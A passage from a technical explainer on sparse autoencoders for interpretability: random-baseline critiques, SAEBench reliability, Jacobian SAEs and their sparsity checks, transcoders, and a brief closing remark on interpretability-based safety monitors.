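The soft-frozen SAE is a weak example of a random SAE. Let $r$ be a latent's starting direction and $f$ a feature's direction, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The latent can move to $0.8r + 0.6f$, which has a similarity of 0.8 to its start and 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0, so this is a large move toward the feature. The encoder is also free to learn. The close match shows that good scores don't require precise directions, but it doesn't show that random directions do equally well.

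The completely frozen SAEs are better evidence against sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. A frozen-decoder SAE reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as its fully trained counterpart. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

The details of their test on artificial data are less discouraging for the Bristol papers than its headline result. TopK, the kind of design those papers use, was the only one that avoided very low recovery. It recovered 99.9% of the true features when all were equally common and 43% when some were much rarer than others. The features it missed in the second case were mostly the rare ones.

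### How repeatable are features and scores?

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn different features, though they should learn much the same ones if SAEs recover the features a model really uses. A good score for one latent therefore doesn't establish that another SAE would find it.

The scores can also vary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. He measured how much a score changes when the same SAE is retested with a different random seed. He also checked whether scores track the known quality of artificial SAEs and whether they distinguish SAEs at different stages of training.

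Two measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin recommends against using them. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether removing latents linked to one concept affects that concept more than others. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. The other measures were also noisier and less able to distinguish between SAEs than researchers had assumed.

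This kind of noise makes small gaps hard to interpret. For instance, the comparison between interpretability scores of 0.87 and 0.90 comes from a single training run and 200 latents per SAE.

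## Can sparse autoencoders be trained to reveal computation?

Auto-interpretability scores rate latents one at a time, so they don't show how a model computes one feature from others. Farnik and colleagues tried to make that computation easier to interpret too. Their Jacobian SAE (JSAE) is a pair of SAEs, one on an MLP's input and one on its output, trained so that few input latents affect each output latent.

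They compare latents to the variables in a computer program. A programmer can make sense of a function with five arguments, but a function with 32,000 is nearly impossible to follow, even if every argument has a clear name. Lucy Farnik (2025), in the blog post *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, goes further, arguing that if no description of a model has sparse connections, interpretability is almost certainly doomed. Even a more capable AI couldn't help, because its explanations would be just as tangled. Farnik labels this part of the post as speculation.

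### Measuring the connections

Suppose the MLP turns an activation vector *x* into *y* = *f*(*x*). The function from input latents to output latents is then:

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k$$

The steps run from right to left. TopK ($\tau_k$) keeps the *k* active input latents, and the first SAE's decoder ($d_x$) turns them back into an activation vector. The MLP transforms this vector, and the second SAE's encoder ($e_y$) converts the result into output latents.

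The Jacobian of this function has a row for each output latent and a column for each input latent. Its entries are the slopes $J_{ij} = \partial s_{y,i} / \partial s_{x,j}$, where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the input and output latents' activations. A slope of 0.5 means that a slight increase in input latent *j* raises output latent *i* by half as much. The loss for training the pair is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

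The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions. The third is an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the slopes, and λ sets its weight. With *k* = 2 and slopes of 0.5, 0, 0.1 and −0.3, the sizes add up to 0.9, so λ = 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.5 × 0.9 / 4 = 0.1125. With λ = 0, the loss trains two ordinary SAEs. According to Farnik's post, the group tried about a dozen penalties and slightly preferred one called SCAD, but chose L1 for simplicity.

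### Avoiding a trillion slopes

A batch of 1,000 tokens with 32,000 latents on each side has 1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 slopes, or about a trillion. But with *k* = 32, only 32 latents are active on each side for any token, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 slopes per token can be non-zero, or about a million for the batch. Including TopK at the start of $f_s$ sets the slopes for inactive input latents to zero without changing the function's output.

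Standard software would still need a separate pass through the network for each of the 32 output latents. Farnik and Aitchison instead derived a formula by hand:

$$J^{(\text{active})} = W_y^{\text{enc(active)}}\,W_2 \cdot \phi'(z) \cdot W_1\,W_x^{\text{dec(active)}}$$

The rightmost matrix contains the directions of the active input latents. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights into and out of the MLP's hidden units, and $\phi'(z)$ contains the slope of each hidden unit's activation function at its current input *z*. The leftmost matrix contains the encoder weights for the active output latents. The calculation takes three matrix multiplications and a few simpler steps.

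In a test on Pythia-70M, training a JSAE pair took 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE. The Jacobian therefore adds only about 10% to the time needed to train two SAEs.

The group also had to change how they trained the two SAEs together. At first, they passed the input SAE's reconstruction through the MLP to produce training data for the output SAE. Early in training, that reconstruction was meaningless, so the output SAE had nothing useful to learn from. They solved this by passing the model's real activations through the MLP instead.

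### The cost of sparser connections

Slopes between active latents are almost never exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues counted how many exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, JSAEs had far fewer slopes above these thresholds than ordinary SAEs.

Raising λ makes the Jacobian sparser but eventually harms reconstruction. Nearly all of this harm is in the output SAE, and the group doesn't explain why. For Pythia-410M they chose λ = 0.5, which makes the Jacobian much sparser than with ordinary SAEs and the model's loss only slightly worse. For Pythia-70M the best value was about 1.

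Auto-interpretability scores were very similar to those of ordinary SAEs in every layer tested in both models. The group computed these scores using fuzzing. In a post, Farnik cites the random-transformer study and warns that this method may be unreliable in some circumstances.

The connections themselves proved harder to interpret. The group looked at the pairs of latents with the largest average slopes and published examples for five of them from Pythia-410M. In four, both latents respond to much the same thing:

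- words such as "didn" and "couldn" just before "'t"
- the prefix "non-"
- parts of German names
- food service

These connections show a feature passing through the MLP but reveal little about how the MLP combines features into new ones. In the fifth pair, the input latent is weakly active on "there" and strongly active on a following "may" or "would". The output latent is active on both words. Farnik and colleagues call the problem of interpreting pairs "very subtle and complex" and leave it to future work.

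### Are the connections learned?

The group repeated the measurements on models with random weights, prompted by the finding that auto-interpretability scores barely differ between trained and random transformers. By contrast, the Jacobian was somewhat sparser for the trained model even with ordinary SAEs. JSAEs widened this gap by increasing sparsity much more in the trained model than in the random one. The published comparisons cover one layer each of Pythia-410M and Pythia-70M.

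A commenter on Farnik's post objected that the trained MLP might simply have smaller outputs. If training only halved an MLP's output, every slope would halve too. A slope of 0.015 would fall to 0.0075, below the 0.01 threshold, and the Jacobian would look sparser even though every connection remained.

A similar problem could arise within the SAEs. If an SAE halved the length of an input latent's direction and doubled the latent's activation, the reconstruction would stay the same but the latent's slopes would halve. Training prevents this by resetting every direction to length 1 after each step.

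That rule doesn't prevent all shrinkage. Suppose an output latent should have an activation of 3 but the encoder gives it 2.7, with its slopes also 10% lower. The resulting squared error is 0.09, only 1% of the squared length of the latent's contribution, so a little shrinkage can be worthwhile.

Farnik and colleagues checked how much of the effect was shrinkage using a family of norms, which measure the overall size of the Jacobian:

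$$\lVert J \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The higher *p* is, the more the norm depends on the largest slopes. For example, slopes of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an L1 norm (*p* = 1) of 1.3 and an L4 norm (*p* = 4) of almost exactly 1. Halving every slope halves both norms. Removing the three small slopes lowers the L1 norm to 1 but leaves the L4 norm almost unchanged.

In layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the group found that JSAEs made the Jacobian slightly smaller overall but that most of the change was a real increase in sparsity. This is good evidence that rescaling doesn't explain the difference between JSAEs and ordinary SAEs.

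But the check doesn't compare trained models with random ones, so it doesn't address the commenter's point. Farnik agreed that more data on that comparison would be useful and suggested dividing the slopes by the L4 norm or the largest slope before counting. That wouldn't fully solve the problem because, as the commenter noted, stretching the model's activations along one direction changes some slopes and not others. Farnik added that the comparison wasn't a central claim of the paper, but the abstract relies on it to conclude that models learn sparse connections through training.

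### Does a small slope mean no connection?

A slope describes the effect of a very small change, so it may not predict the effect of a larger one. Farnik and colleagues tested this by subtracting 1 from an input latent's activation, a large change since the median activation was 2.5. In Pythia-410M, the slope almost exactly predicted how much the output latent changed for 97.7% of 10 million pairs.

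This is because most of the relationships are linear. In a sample of 10,000, 88% were linear, 10% had a jump, with the output zero on one side and linear on the other, and 2% had other shapes. JSAEs had more linear relationships than ordinary SAEs, so part of this simplicity comes from their training.

Most of the failures occurred near a jump, where subtracting 1 pushed the output latent out of the top *k*. Its activation then fell to zero even though its slope had been close to zero. These failures are rare for a single pair, but each input latent has 32 active output latents. At a rate of 2.3% per pair, about half of all such changes would have at least one badly predicted effect if failures were independent.

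The test also leaves out output latents that start inactive, since their slopes are zero by definition. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often such latents matter, using ordinary TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream. In 74–89% of cases, setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next SAE selected. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for most of the change in activations. Many unselected latents score just below the cutoff, so a small change can activate them. Li didn't test JSAEs, and a whole transformer layer includes attention as well as an MLP, so the rate for JSAEs may differ.

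Li then used the slopes to predict every latent's new score and selected the top *k* again. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this lowered the median error in predicting the new activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But in a test of subject-verb agreement, the better-predicted activations gave worse predictions of the language model's output. The latents that switched on or off implied a larger change than occurred inside the model. Some of the connections that slopes miss may therefore come from the SAE's selection rule and not from the model.

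A sparse Jacobian can also miss an output latent's joint dependence on several input latents. Suppose either of two input latents is enough to keep an output latent active at the same strength. Changing one alone has no effect, so both Jacobian entries are zero, but removing both turns the output latent off.

The Jacobian also changes from token to token. An output latent might depend on three input latents for one token and three others for the next, and therefore on hundreds over a whole text. The program analogy requires a short list of arguments that stays the same across tokens, which the penalty doesn't directly encourage.

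The penalty changes the SAEs but not the language model's weights, so JSAEs give a sparser description of the same MLP than ordinary SAEs do. Farnik acknowledges in a post that the sparser description may omit important causal connections, and asks how researchers could tell whether it is the true one.

### Transcoders make something else sparse

Transcoders are another way to simplify an MLP. A transcoder is a much wider MLP that learns to predict the original MLP's output from its input, with only a few hidden units active at a time.

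| Method | What it learns to produce | What is sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | A copy of one activation vector | The latents |
| JSAE pair | Copies of the MLP's input and output | The latents on both sides and the connections between them |
| Transcoder | The MLP's output, from its input | The hidden units of the replacement MLP |

A transcoder's hidden unit shows that the MLP does something related to a concept, such as food service. A JSAE is meant to show which few input features the MLP used to compute an output feature. Because of this difference, Farnik and colleagues think a meaningful numerical comparison of the two methods would first require much better ways to evaluate explanations of MLPs.

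Transcoders have a clearer advantage over ordinary SAEs on the usual scores. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs trained on MLP outputs with "skip transcoders", which add a direct linear path from input to output. On Pythia-410M, the skip transcoder had a fuzzing score of 89.5%, against 78.4% for the SAE, and raised the language model's loss slightly less. The gap was smaller on Gemma 2 2B, at 84.6% against 80.5%. The random-transformer results are a reason for caution here too, since Paulo and colleagues didn't test a random model.

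### Extending JSAEs to more of the model

JSAEs explain one MLP at a time and don't cover attention, so they remain far from Aitchison's aim of understanding the full network. The hand-derived formula also applies only to the older MLP design used in GPT-2 and Pythia. Most recent models use gated MLPs, in which one set of hidden units scales another. Farnik and colleagues expect the formula to be fairly easy to adapt, but the connections in gated MLPs might still be less sparse.

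The most direct follow-up had mixed results. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) trained JSAEs on a four-layer toy model with 216,000 parameters. They ranked the connections between latents by importance, kept only the strongest, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, varying the number of connections kept. An SAE pair scores well if the predictions stay close to the original with few connections, so uniformly shrinking the slopes wouldn't improve the score.

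Over all four MLPs, JSAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary TopK SAEs. They were 24.5% better in the second layer and 9.6% better in the third, but 14.1% worse in the fourth. They were also much worse in the first layer. Fillingham and colleagues suspect poor tuning there, and all the first-layer scores were too small to affect the total much.

JSAEs couldn't be trained effectively across whole transformer layers. To address this, Fillingham and colleagues proposed "Staircase SAEs", in which each layer's SAE can reuse the latents of earlier layers. These scored 63% better than TopK SAEs after adjusting for their larger number of possible connections, but 29% worse without adjusting.

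*Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a different way of using Jacobians to train SAEs and calls JSAEs "unrelated but worth mentioning".

Some researchers have moved away from the goal of explaining a whole model. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which starts from particular safety tasks. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would focus less on fully explaining neural networks and more on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had been difficult to produce, while translating a model's internal activity into text was proving feasible. Anthropic is building some of its production monitors on tools that do this, but the team doesn't yet consider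 them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
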